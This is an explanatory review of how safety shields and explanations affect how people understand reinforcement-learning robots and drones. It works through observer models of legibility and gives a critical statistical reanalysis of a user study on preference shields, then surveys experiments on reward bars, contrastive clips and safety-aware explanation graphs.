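A shield can make behaviour harder to understand when the observer does not know the rule it enforces. In an example by Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot on a grid takes a longer route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The detour looks needless to an observer who does not know about the arm.

Chakraborti and colleagues use this and similar grids to distinguish three kinds of plan. Explicable plans are close to what the observer expected, predictable plans leave few ways to continue, and legible plans leave few possible goals. The robot's detour is not explicable, but it becomes predictable once the robot has set off, because this robot cannot go backwards and the observer can tell how the route will continue. Each of the six routes across the open grid is explicable, since it is as short as the observer would expect, but the observer cannot predict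 which one the drone will take.

Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicability matters less as people get used to an agent's quirks. A drone that makes the same detour every day will soon stop surprising people who live nearby, though it may still surprise visitors.

Abrupt interventions are harder to get used to. If a safety filter brakes only at the last moment, the drone heads straight for the wall until then, so its movement gives no warning of the stop. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that people became less confident about a robot's intent when its movement departed too far from what they expected. The paper's planner therefore keeps the movement within a set distance of the expected path. Many safety filters also keep their changes as small as possible, but they measure the change from the agent's proposed action, which an observer usually cannot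 see.

### How a detour can point to the wrong goal

An observer who does not know the agent's goal may draw the wrong conclusion from a detour. The model of legibility by Dragan and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how far the observer's belief shifts. It assumes that people judge each possible goal by how efficient the movement so far would be if that were the goal:

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp( −[ C + V(q, G) − V(s, G) ] )

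Here P(G) is the observer's initial belief in goal G, C is the cost of the path so far, and V(x, G) is the cost of the cheapest path from x to G. The drone started at s and is now at q. If every move costs 1, the expression in square brackets is the number of moves the drone has wasted if G is its goal.

Suppose the drone starts in 1A, at the western edge of a map without wind. Its target is a roof four cells north, in 1E. A second roof lies four cells east, in 5A, and the observer thinks either roof is equally likely to be the target. A school occupies cells 1B to 2D, and the shield does not let the drone fly over it, so the drone flies two cells east, four north and two west.

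The first move east starts a shortest route to the wrong roof. If the drone were heading for the true target, the move would seem to waste two steps, because the drone would have to come back. An observer who doesn't know the rule about the school therefore lowers the probability of the true target to e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²), or about 12 per cent. An observer who knows the rule has no reason to change their mind, because the same move also starts the shortest permitted route to the true target.

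| Drone's position | Belief in the true target without knowing the rule | Belief when the observer knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1A (start) | 50% | 50% |
| 2A | 12% | 50% |
| 3A | 2% | 50% |
| 3B | 12% | 88% |
| 3C | 50% | 98% |
| 3D | 88% | Over 99% |
| 3E | 98% | Over 99% |

Without a shield, the drone would have flown straight north, and the observer would have been 88 per cent sure of the true target after one move. With the shield, an observer who does not know the rule thinks the wrong roof is the more likely target until the drone is halfway through its flight.

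*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a legibility score for a whole movement by averaging the observer's belief in the true goal, with more weight on the early part. If the weights fall evenly from 8 for the first move to 1 for the last, the same detour scores 0.38 for the observer who does not know the rule and 0.77 for the one who does.

The numbers depend on how strongly people react to wasted moves. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) divides the cost by a factor λ, which is larger for people who pay less attention. With λ = 4, the belief in the true target falls only to 27 per cent at 3A, instead of 2 per cent. The detour misleads a distracted observer less, but the observer also learns less from a movement that points to the right goal.

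A more basic problem is that people may not judge movements by length at all. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that human expectations are rarely available as an explicit cost function, and suggests estimating them from movements that people demonstrate or endorse.

Some detours can make the agent's goal easier to predict. If the second roof were directly behind the first, flying straight north would not show which one was the goal, but an early turn might. Legible robots are designed to make such detours. In an experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, a robot hand reaching for one of two objects swings away from the other. But a shield chooses a route for safety, so the route indicates the right goal only by chance.

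### Training agents to be clear without a shield

Engineers who want a predictable agent can also make predictability part of what it learns. Jarne Ornia and colleagues train agents to maximise

expected return − k · h

where h is the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty per step about the agent's next state, and k sets how much predictability counts. Unlike a permissive shield, this penalty also affects the agent where it is safe. For example, a 10 per cent chance that the wind diverts a move adds 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so a drone trained this way has a reason to avoid windy cells even over open fields.

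On a simulated highway, cars trained with k = 1 drove about 10% slower than cars trained with a standard algorithm and stopped overtaking, but they earned slightly more total reward because their episodes lasted longer. At a roundabout, they instead kept up a high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and driving fast got them through it sooner. Speeding through lowers the entropy rate, which reflects how well a statistical model can forecast the car's next state, but it may not make the car any easier to deal with for a pedestrian waiting to cross.

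An agent can also make itself easier to predict by choosing where it goes. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), an agent in a maze avoids an empty room because its sequence of actions there would be harder to predict.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, trained agents for legibility instead. The reward for an action is the probability that an observer who saw the action would assign to the agent's true goal. In one test, two agents had to collect six food items together. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer it from the leader's moves. On grids of 10 by 10 cells and larger, the follower identified the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner when the leader had been trained for legibility. On smaller grids, the gain was at most about one step.

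When the same kind of team hunted moving prey, the legible leader shortened the hunt from 113 steps to about 90 on the smallest grid, but made no significant difference to its length on the two larger ones. Faria and colleagues suggest that the leader's detours gave the prey time to regroup. The followers were programs that inferred goals with Bayes' rule, so it is unclear how much people would benefit.

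Goyal and colleagues tested legible motion on people. Each of 45 participants repeatedly walked down a narrow hallway towards an oncoming robot, which used five controllers in turn. One controller made the robot's destination as clear as possible. This helped little, because the destination is obvious in a hallway and a pedestrian needs to predict which side the robot will pass on. Participants rated the robot's competence with this controller at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.05 for a controller not designed to be legible, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two controllers that signalled the passing side and adapted it to the person scored 5.66 and 5.75, significantly higher than the scores for the other two.

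People also walked more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on. But the five controllers did not differ significantly in how well participants felt they could tell where the robot was going. So people can coordinate better with a robot without feeling that they understand it better.

A shield makes an agent more predictable only if its rule concerns something the observer needs to predict. A shield that makes a robot always pass on the right could help an oncoming pedestrian predict which side it will take, while one that keeps it off the carpet would not. Goyal and colleagues did not test a fixed passing rule in their hallway study.

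### What the argument needs

The argument that a shield makes an agent's behaviour easier to predict by constraining it holds only if the observer knows the shield's rule, the rule applies often, and the action the shield substitutes is itself predictable.

Unlike a passer-by, a user who picks a preference knows the rule from the start. Engineers can tell people about a safety rule, but even a simple rule may have consequences that are hard to foresee, such as the ban on flying east from a cell four columns away from the nearest building.

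The second condition conflicts with the aim of interfering as little as possible, because a permissive shield rarely affects a well-trained agent and so rarely helps an observer predict what it will do. But a shield's rule can shape an agent's route even when the shield never intervenes, as with the drones that learned to fly all the way around a building. An observer who knew that rule could have predicted much of the flight.

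Designers have the most control over the third condition. When the preference shield of Angelopoulos and colleagues blocks an unsafe move, it chooses the replacement partly at random. In the earlier example, a blocked move west became a move north two-thirds of the time and a move east otherwise, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. If the shield always substituted the preferred action whenever that action was safe, a user who knew that the shield would block the move west could predict the replacement with certainty, but the drone would sometimes earn a little less reward.

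*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends the same principle for robots in general. It says that both normal and recovery behaviour should be predictable, and that robots should use communication to clear up any remaining ambiguity, not to make up for movements people cannot understand.

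## Did a preference shield make a robot clearer to people than explanations did?

A preference shield has a better chance than most shields of making a robot's behaviour easier to understand, because people who choose a preference know part of the shield's rule before the robot moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested theirs on 26 people at the University of Naples Federico II. The participants found the robot clearest when it followed their preferences and also explained itself. Preferences alone did better than explanations alone on only one of three questions about transparency, and the statistical evidence for that result is weak.

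### Four versions of one robot

The participants were 15 men and 11 women aged 18 to 49, with an average age of about 26. Fifteen participants had come across robots before, but none knew the set-up.

Each participant dealt with four versions of the robot in a random order. Each time, they set up the grid and chose one of the four preferences, such as keeping to the north. The robot then learned to reach the goal. The versions differed in whether the shield applied the preference and whether the robot gave explanations:

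| | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot ignores the preference | Neither | Explanations only |
| Shield applies the preference | Preferences only | Both |

Participants stated a preference every time, even to the two versions that ignored it.

Participants rated the robot from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("totally"). Legibility, predictability and expectability had one question each. Three more asked how safe and comfortable they would feel interacting with the robot again, and how reliable they would expect it to be. Another 16 came from an established questionnaire about how people perceive robots, including how sociable the robots seem. The whole session took 20 to 30 minutes, which left less than eight minutes for each version.

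Angelopoulos and colleagues expected the robot that only gave explanations to be more transparent than the one that neither gave explanations nor followed preferences. They also expected the robots that followed preferences to be more transparent than those that did not, and the robot that did both to be the most transparent.

### What the participants reported

The researchers compared each pair of versions with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same version. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there were no real difference between the versions. The table lists every p-value below .05, the usual threshold for calling a difference significant. A dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

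| Rating | Both vs neither | Both vs explanations only | Both vs preferences only | Preferences only vs explanations only | Preferences only vs neither | Explanations only vs neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | .004 | .001 | – | .017 | – | – |
| Predictability | .009 | .002 | – | – | – | – |
| Expectability | .003 | .002 | .037 | – | – | – |
| Overall transparency | .002 | < .001 | .036 | .030 | – | – |
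| Safety | .003 | .002 | .007 | – | – | – |
| Comfort | < .001 | .005 | .039 | – | .036 | – |
| Reliability | .020 | – | – | – | – | – |

Overall transparency is a weighted sum of the first three ratings. The table corrects one p-value, for the difference in safety between both and neither. Angelopoulos and colleagues report p < .001, but their test statistic, −3.019, corresponds to p = .003.

The prediction about explanations failed. The robot that only gave explanations did not differ significantly from the robot with neither explanations nor a shield on any of the seven ratings, and its transparency ratings were slightly lower.

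The results partly supported the prediction about preferences. Participants rated the robot with only preferences as more legible than the robot with only explanations (p = .017). But they did not rate it significantly higher than the robot with neither on legibility, predictability or expectability. This second comparison tests whether the preference shield makes a robot clearer by itself.

Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the third prediction confirmed because the robot with both preferences and explanations had the highest overall transparency. But its lead over the robot with only preferences came mainly from expectability, and the two did not differ significantly in legibility or predictability.

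### Which results survive a correction?

Four versions form six pairs, so comparing every pair on seven ratings takes 42 tests. If participants had seen no difference between the versions, about two of these tests would have been significant by chance. The study found 20 significant differences, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, even though the tests overlap. It could still explain some of the individual results.

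The more tests researchers run, the more likely they are to get a false positive. With six independent tests at .05, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The *Bonferroni correction* compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05 / 6, or about .008, for the six comparisons on each rating. Angelopoulos and colleagues do not report any correction.

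This omission is common. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, examined 110 papers from a leading conference on human-robot interaction and found that about 11 per cent lacked a correction they needed. When the researchers applied a correction to the papers that reported p-values, about 40 per cent of the results were no longer significant.

The difference in legibility between preferences only and explanations only is not significant after correction, because its p-value of .017 is about twice the corrected threshold. It is also not significant under the Holm correction, a more lenient method that compares the smallest p-value with .05 / 6, the next with .05 / 5, and so on. The .017 is the third smallest p-value for legibility, so it would have to be below .05 / 4, or .0125.

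The robot with both the shield and explanations was in 17 of the 20 comparisons that were significant before correction, and 12 of those 17 remain significant under the Bonferroni correction. The difference in predictability between this robot and the one with neither (p = .009) narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold but is significant under the Holm correction. None of the three significant comparisons between other versions remains significant under either correction.

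The best-supported finding is that participants found a robot that explained itself clearer when a shield also made it follow their preferences. They rated it higher than the robot with explanations only on all three transparency questions. These differences remain significant at a threshold of .0028, which corrects for all 18 tests on those questions.

The evidence that explanations add anything to a preference shield is much weaker. After correction, the only significant difference between the condition with both and the preferences-only condition was in perceived safety (p = .007). Participants felt safer with a robot that followed their preference and explained itself than with one that followed it silently, but the study does not establish that they understood it better.

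### Too few people for small effects

*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose the number of participants in advance to reach a certain power, which is unusual in this field. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) found that only five of 68 experiments from two robotics conferences reported a power analysis.

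The Naples researchers aimed for 85 per cent power to detect an effect of d = 0.25. When the same people rate both versions, d is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The number of people needed is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 1.04) / d)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold of .05 and 1.04 from the power of 85 per cent. For d = 0.25, this gives 144 people, and an exact calculation for a paired t-test adds one or two. With 26 people, the chance of detecting such an effect is less than one in four.

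The researchers may have meant a different measure of effect size, f, which describes how far the averages of several conditions are spread out. In a worked example by Bartlett and colleagues, where each participant experiences four conditions and f = 0.253, the study needs 23 people for 80 per cent power, so 26 would be about right for f = 0.25 and slightly higher power. But that calculation is for a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the four conditions differ at all. Angelopoulos and colleagues report only comparisons between pairs, which need far more people to detect small differences.

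The number of people the study needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests d = 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest effect of interest in psychology. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 per cent power in a comparison of two ratings takes 52 people, twice as many as took part in Naples.

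The dashes in the table are therefore weak evidence that two versions were equally clear. A preference shield or explanations could each make a robot somewhat easier to understand than plain learning does, and a study of this size would probably not detect the difference.

Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 26 people, a paired t-test is significant only if the measured effect is at least d = 0.40. If the true effect were 0.25, the test could detect it only when the measured effect was more than 50% too large. The same is roughly true of the Wilcoxon test, so the significant differences in the table are probably larger than the real ones.

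A repeat of the study might not find the difference in legibility. Brysbaert points out that an effect with a p-value of .05 has only about a 50 per cent chance of being significant again in an identical study. For a p-value of .017, the chance is about two in three if the measured effect is exactly right, and lower if the study overestimated it.

No replication is known. *What is behind the curtain?* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of the work, with the same number of participants and main conclusions, so it is not a second piece of evidence.

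### Do preferences and explanations strengthen each other?

Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that explanations further amplify the benefit of following preferences. This could mean only that the robot with both did best, or that the two work better together than their separate effects would suggest, which statisticians call an *interaction*. There is some sign of an interaction in the results, because following preferences made a clear difference when the robot gave explanations, but no significant difference to the three transparency questions when it did not.

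A significant result next to a non-significant one does not show that the two effects differ. For example, p-values of .04 and .06 can come from effects of almost the same size. Researchers have to test the difference directly. Langenberg, Janczyk and colleagues (2022), in *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations*, explain how to express an interaction as a single number per person when each factor has only two levels. In this study, it would be

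interaction = (both − explanations only) − (preferences only − neither)

Suppose a participant rates the robot's legibility at 6 when it follows the preference and explains itself, 3 when it only explains itself, 5 when it only follows the preference, and 4 when it does neither. Following the preference raises the rating by 3 points with explanations and by 1 point without them, so the interaction for this participant is 2. If the average interaction over all participants is reliably above zero, following preferences helps more when the robot also explains itself.

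The same ratings would also allow a better test of the shield itself, one that uses all four ratings from each person. The published tests use only two at a time. For this participant, the two versions that followed preferences average 5.5 and the two that ignored them average 3.5, so the overall effect of following preferences is 2 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues could calculate both numbers from their existing data. The overall effect of preferences might well be significant, since the robot with both preferences and explanations did so much better than the one with only explanations. An interaction would be harder to establish because it combines the measurement errors of four ratings. Brysbaert estimates that testing an interaction takes at least 100 participants.

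### A robot that ignores a request

Participants told all four robots what they wanted, but two did something else. The ratings may therefore reflect how people feel about a robot that disregards them. Someone who asks a robot to keep north and watches it go south has good reason to rate its behaviour as unexpected. They may also answer that they do not understand why it moved that way when they mean that they do not understand why it ignored them.

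Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar reason why explanations alone did poorly. They suggest that people may have felt disconnected from a robot that explained its actions but disregarded their preferences. They add that the robot with neither the shield nor explanations may have set more consistent expectations because it didn't explain its actions.

The sociability ratings support this account. Participants rated the robot with explanations only as less sociable than each of the other three versions, including the one that silently ignored them (p < .001 for each comparison). These differences remain significant after correction for six comparisons. The largest, between explanations only and preferences only, has the strongest test statistic in the study (z = −3.967). Sociability is also a more dependable measure than the transparency ratings because it combines answers to several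 questions, and those answers were reasonably consistent with one another.

One possible reason is that an explanation draws attention to the disregarded request. A contrastive explanation such as "the robot selected south because, if it had selected north, ..." mentions the direction the participant asked for and then justifies not taking it. The researchers also suggest that the explaining robot seemed more autonomous, which may have clashed with its lack of response to people's wishes. The evidence for this is weaker, because the explaining robot's agency ratings did not differ significantly from those of the robot with neither a shield nor explanations.

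Explanations can do better when nobody has asked the robot for anything. In the charging-station experiment by Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, better explanations raised overall transparency ratings (effect size 0.18) more than more predictable behaviour (0.08) or more legible behaviour (0.03) did. Part of this advantage arises because the overall rating includes questions about explanation quality. But explanations also had the largest effect on the questions about how the robot works in general (0.13, compared with 0.07 for predictability and 0.03 for legibility).

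Each of those participants saw a single robot in a picture, so the two experiments are hard to compare directly. Still, the contrast is a reason not to take the Naples result as evidence that explanations fail in general. In their conclusion, Angelopoulos and colleagues make a narrower claim that fits their data better. They say that simple explanations may not increase transparency if the robot ignores the user's preferences.

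The evidence for the shield has the same problem. The participants compared a robot that did what they asked with one that did not, and a person can notice obedience without understanding anything else about the robot. A group that never stated a preference would have helped to separate noticing obedience from understanding the robot. If that group rated the plain robot higher than the Naples participants did, disappointment at being ignored would account for part of the shield's apparent benefit.

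### What else differed between the versions?

In the published algorithm, the robot gives an explanation when the shield changes the agent's proposed action. With preferences switched off, the shield would change only unsafe moves. The robot with only explanations might therefore have given them much less often than the robot with both explanations and preferences. Or it might have followed a different rule and explained ordinary moves too.

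Angelopoulos and colleagues do not say which rule it followed or how many explanations participants received. This makes it harder to interpret the study's best-supported result, the difference between the robot with both and the robot with explanations only. If the robot with both gave more explanations, or more informative ones, then the two differed in more than whether they followed preferences.

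It is also unclear whether the safety check was active in all four versions. The researchers say the two versions that followed preferences used the shield, and they call the version with neither preferences nor explanations traditional reinforcement learning. If the shield was completely off in the versions that ignored preferences, the robot could have run into obstacles while it explored. Participants might then have rated it less safe and less predictable because of the collisions, whatever they thought about how it responded to their wishes.

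The versions may also have differed in performance, because a preference speeds up learning if it points towards the goal and can slow it down if it does not. With the shield on, some participants may have seen a more competent robot and others one that took more detours. The study reports ratings for all preferences together, so readers cannot tell whether the shield also made the robot clearer when it slowed the robot down.

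### One question for each kind of understanding

A single rating can be wrong if someone misreads the question or selects the wrong answer by accident. Several questions about the same thing tend to average out such errors, and Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four for any complex attitude. The Naples study used only one question each for legibility, predictability and expectability. For single questions, Schrum and colleagues advise *non-parametric* tests, such as the Wilcoxon test, which make fewer assumptions about the data than tests based on averages.

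Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues later argued that a single question about transparency is too narrow and unreliable. They instead developed a 26-item questionnaire from 64 candidate questions, using answers from 1,223 people. Its three groups of items cover how hard the robot is to understand, how well it explains itself and how predictable it is.

Their results also suggest that people may not separate the different kinds of understanding well. Making the robot more explainable, legible or predictable raised the scores for all three groups. A participant in Naples who rated the robot as more legible may have meant only that it generally made sense.

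To get a single transparency score, Angelopoulos and colleagues assumed that one underlying quantity influenced all three answers, and estimated how strongly each answer reflected it. They then used these estimates as weights:

T = 0.385 · legibility + 0.352 · predictability + 0.299 · expectability

The weights add up to 1.036 instead of 1, so a participant who answered 7 to every question would score 7.25. This does not affect the comparisons, because all three weights are too large by almost exactly the same proportion, and multiplying every score by the same number does not change the result of a Wilcoxon test.

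However, the score adds little to the evidence because it only recombines the three answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that their model fits the data well, but it would fit nearly any set of ratings because it has six free parameters and only six numbers to match, the variances and covariances of the three answers.

All of these measures record how well participants felt they understood the robot. Nobody asked them to predict its next move, although this would have been easy on a grid with four directions. In the Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues, such ratings did not indicate how accurate participants were, so the Naples ratings may not show who could have predicted the robot's moves.

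### Did clarity make people feel safer?

Angelopoulos and colleagues also conclude that greater transparency leads to greater safety, comfort and reliability. In the journal version, they refer instead to people's perception of these qualities, which is more precise because the study did not measure accidents or failures. But they still claim that transparency causes these perceptions to improve, which the study's design cannot support.

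The researchers varied preferences and explanations, then asked about transparency and safety at the same time. Participants may have felt safer because they understood the robot better. They may equally have felt safer and rated the robot as clearer because it did what they asked. To support the claim, the researchers would at least need to show that the people whose transparency ratings rose most also felt the largest increase in safety. They do not report such an analysis.

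The ratings also did not always change together. Participants found the robot with preferences only more legible than the one with explanations only, but did not rate it as significantly safer, more comfortable or more reliable. Comfort differed significantly between the robot with preferences only and the one with neither (p = .036), but none of the transparency ratings did. The only significant difference in reliability was between the robot with both and the one with neither. None of these differences remained significant after correction, so they neither support nor rule out a link between the ratings.

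Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a link between transparency and trust. They randomly assigned 901 people to watch one of two videos of the humanoid robot Pepper, which behaved more transparently in one of them. People who saw the more transparent robot trusted its performance (d = 0.73) and its morals (d = 0.38) more, and felt less anxious about it (d = 0.30). Because people were assigned at random, the difference between the videos must have caused these effects. But the more transparent robot may have gained trust by seeming more communicative, whether or not viewers understood it better.

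## How well do after-the-fact explanations work without a shield?

The robot in Naples explained one move at a time, in one sentence. Researchers have also tested much richer explanations, including videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and charts of the rewards it expects. The best of these roughly doubled how often people answered questions about an agent correctly, so the Naples study compared the preference shield with a weak form of explanation. But even with the best explanations, people answered wrongly more than a third of the time, and the explanations did not reliably help them predict what the agent would do next.

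### How programs produce explanations

A *local* explanation concerns a single decision, while a *global* one describes the agent's behaviour as a whole. *Reward decomposition* is local. It splits the value an agent expects from an action into types of reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had their agent learn a separate Q-function for each type c and choose its actions by the sum:

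Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

An observer sees one bar per type. For example, a drone's values might look like this:

| Direction | Delivery | Moves | Crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| East | 8 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

The drone flies east because that longer route loses two points but avoids a risk worth three. The agent chooses by these same numbers, so the explanation is accurate by construction. However, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out that engineers have to design the agent and its reward for reward decomposition. The method is therefore not strictly post-hoc, although people see the bars after the decision.

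To make saliency maps, Anderson and colleagues changed one thing in the scene at a time, for instance by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much each Q-value changed. The more the Q-value changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

A *policy summary* is a global explanation made of short clips from important moments. One way to find them is to look for large gaps between the Q-value of the agent's preferred action and that of an alternative, since a wrong move there would greatly reduce the expected reward.

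Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, added the alternative to the clip. Their program makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for k steps. Viewers see the two outcomes together. The program selects the moments with the highest

importance = | V(s_chosen) − V(s_alternative) |

where the two states are those the agent reaches after k steps, and V is its own estimate of how good a state is. The researchers called these clips *contrastive highlights*. In the full paper, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, explain why they did not select moments by the gap in Q-values. In their highway simulation, the car usually steered straight back after the forced move, so the two outcomes looked almost identical.

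*GANterfactual-RL* describes *counterfactual explanations* that change the situation instead of the action. They show an altered game screen on which the agent would have acted differently. For our drone, the picture might show the building one cell further east, in which case the drone would have flown north.

### What richer explanations achieve

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 students who had no training in AI. As in the Naples study, there were four versions (bars, maps, both or neither), but each student was given only one. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of four objects it would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

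Only people who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = .005). The bars also showed a flaw in the agent, which predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy. It had learned these predictions while it was still making random moves, some of which hit its allies. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

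The explanations did not consistently improve predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. At another, everyone who had only the reward bars was wrong. Some participants with both explanations tried to consider all the information, while those with neither used simpler rules that happened to work, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". Of the 27 times a participant ran out of time, 17 were in the group with both explanations.

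Amitai and colleagues found a clearer benefit from combining explanations. They trained three simulated cars to value speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane differently. Participants watched four moments of each car's driving and judged which of two rewards it cared about more. In Septon and colleagues' account of the task, people could also answer that the car was indifferent, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The first study assigned each of 115 people to one kind of explanation:

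| Explanation | Correct answers | Satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary only | 31% | 5.4 |
| Contrastive clips | 42% | 4.9 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Clips and bars | 64% | 5.29 |

The combination did significantly better than each of the others. In a second study, 49 people used all three local explanations, and the results were almost the same (40, 48 and 63 per cent). The bars indicate why the car preferred an action, and the clips add what the alternative would have led to.

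The choice of moments also mattered. When Amitai and colleagues selected moments by how often they occurred, some were uninformative, and for those only the combination was more useful than random guessing. A robot that explains moves as it makes them, as the one in Naples did, will often explain uninformative ones.

Other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. According to *GANterfactual-RL*, counterfactual screens helped people work out agents' strategies but did not help them choose the right agent for a task. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted what a Pacman agent would do no better with saliency maps than with plain screenshots.

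### Does contrast itself help?

The Naples robot used contrastive sentences, a form with some support in research on how people explain things to each other. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether the form makes an agent easier to understand. Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in the lower half, goes down in the upper half, and stays put if blocked. The researchers then described other agents in the maze using decision trees, diagrams of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. A complete tree gave an action at every end point, while a contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from Alice and read "same as Alice" everywhere else.

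People predicted the agent's move in a marked cell while looking at the tree. The researchers compared small and large trees of both kinds and used response time as their main measure.

| Size of the trees | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete | Complete |
| Both large | Complete | No significant difference |
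| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The contrastive tree never had a significant advantage, even when it was much smaller. Accuracy did not differ significantly either. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort. They excluded 36 of their 87 recruits because they failed practice questions, so the results apply mainly to people who can read such trees. Contrast might help more when the complete description is too large to take in.

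People also seem to want explanations that do more than compare two moves. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants preferred example explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The example was simple enough that explaining one action may have seemed trivial, and the same could be true of a robot on a small grid.

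The Naples sentences were at a disadvantage because they were local and brief and came with no other explanation. Their contrastive form probably did little to make up for this.

### Explaining the task and safety together

An agent with a safety mechanism may act either to complete its task or to avoid danger, and reward bars do not necessarily separate the two. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, designed an explanation that does. Their method trains two critics, which estimate what will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy:

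Q_task(s, a) = expected discounted sum of future rewards

Q_risk(s, a) = expected discounted sum of future safety costs

The critics need only the agent's recorded behaviour, so they work for an agent that has already finished training.

The program then groups similar states and labels each group in plain English, using terms the user supplies. It draws the groups as a graph, with arrows showing the agent's actions and the probability that each leads to another group. The graph also shows each group's average task and risk values. If the agent has a separate safety policy, the program labels each arrow a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices there. For our drone, one group might be labeled "close to a building", with a high risk value and an arrow west marked as a safety decision.

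Developers can use the graph to find weaknesses. Shefin and colleagues located states with high risk values and forced the agent to take harmful actions there. They then added a post-shield that hands control to a safety policy whenever the learned risk estimate, Q_risk, exceeds a threshold.

The xSRL study tested the explanations on 270 people, in nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three explanations for an agent with one of three safety methods. The local explanation gave task and risk values at single moments, the global one was a graph without these values, and xSRL combined the two. Participants watched videos of a simulated agent avoiding obstacles on the way to a goal. They then said what it would probably do in a risky state, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They did this for the agent under attack, both with and without its safety mechanism.

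| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agent | Correct, protected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Local values | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues say their results confirm their prediction that xSRL would do best, but the main text of the paper reports no significance tests. Each percentage covers 270 answers, three from each of 90 people. For the protected agent, xSRL leads the plain graph by only ten answers (209 to 199). Even if all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The advantage of a graph over local values is more convincing, with a gap of 33 answers for the unprotected agent.

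People also answered more questions correctly about protected agents, whichever explanation they saw. But these agents also behaved more competently, so people could do well without the explanation by assuming that the agents would avoid danger and reach their goals. The higher scores therefore may not show that constraining an agent makes it easier to understand. The study had no group that saw only the videos, which would have shown how much of the accuracy came from such assumptions.

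### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

In the first highway study, people who saw only a policy summary gave the highest average satisfaction rating and the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination of clips and bars last, and one called it "too confusing for me", even though it led to the most correct answers.

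People can also feel they understand an explanation that barely helps them. One of the four explanations in the Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues was a plain description of the agent's next action. People rated their understanding of it at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.56 they gave videos of similar situations from the agent's training. But with the descriptions they identified the agent's goal correctly 28.7 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, and with the videos they did so almost twice as often. When people felt "very confident" about an answer based on a description, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time.

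A sentence about the next move is easy to understand but contains little information about the agent's goal. The Naples ratings could understate how informative the sentences were if participants learned something from them but disliked the robot.

Tests with right answers avoid this problem, but Gyevnar and Towers point out that they need careful design too. If an explanation names the agent's next action, asking people to predict that action is trivial, so researchers must leave the action out of the explanation or ask about something else. They could ask about the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge, but there is no agreed way to determine an agent's sub-goals. When people work alongside an agent, researchers can measure the team's score or count how often the partners get in each other's way. A good score does not prove that the explanation helped, since a team can succeed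 without one.

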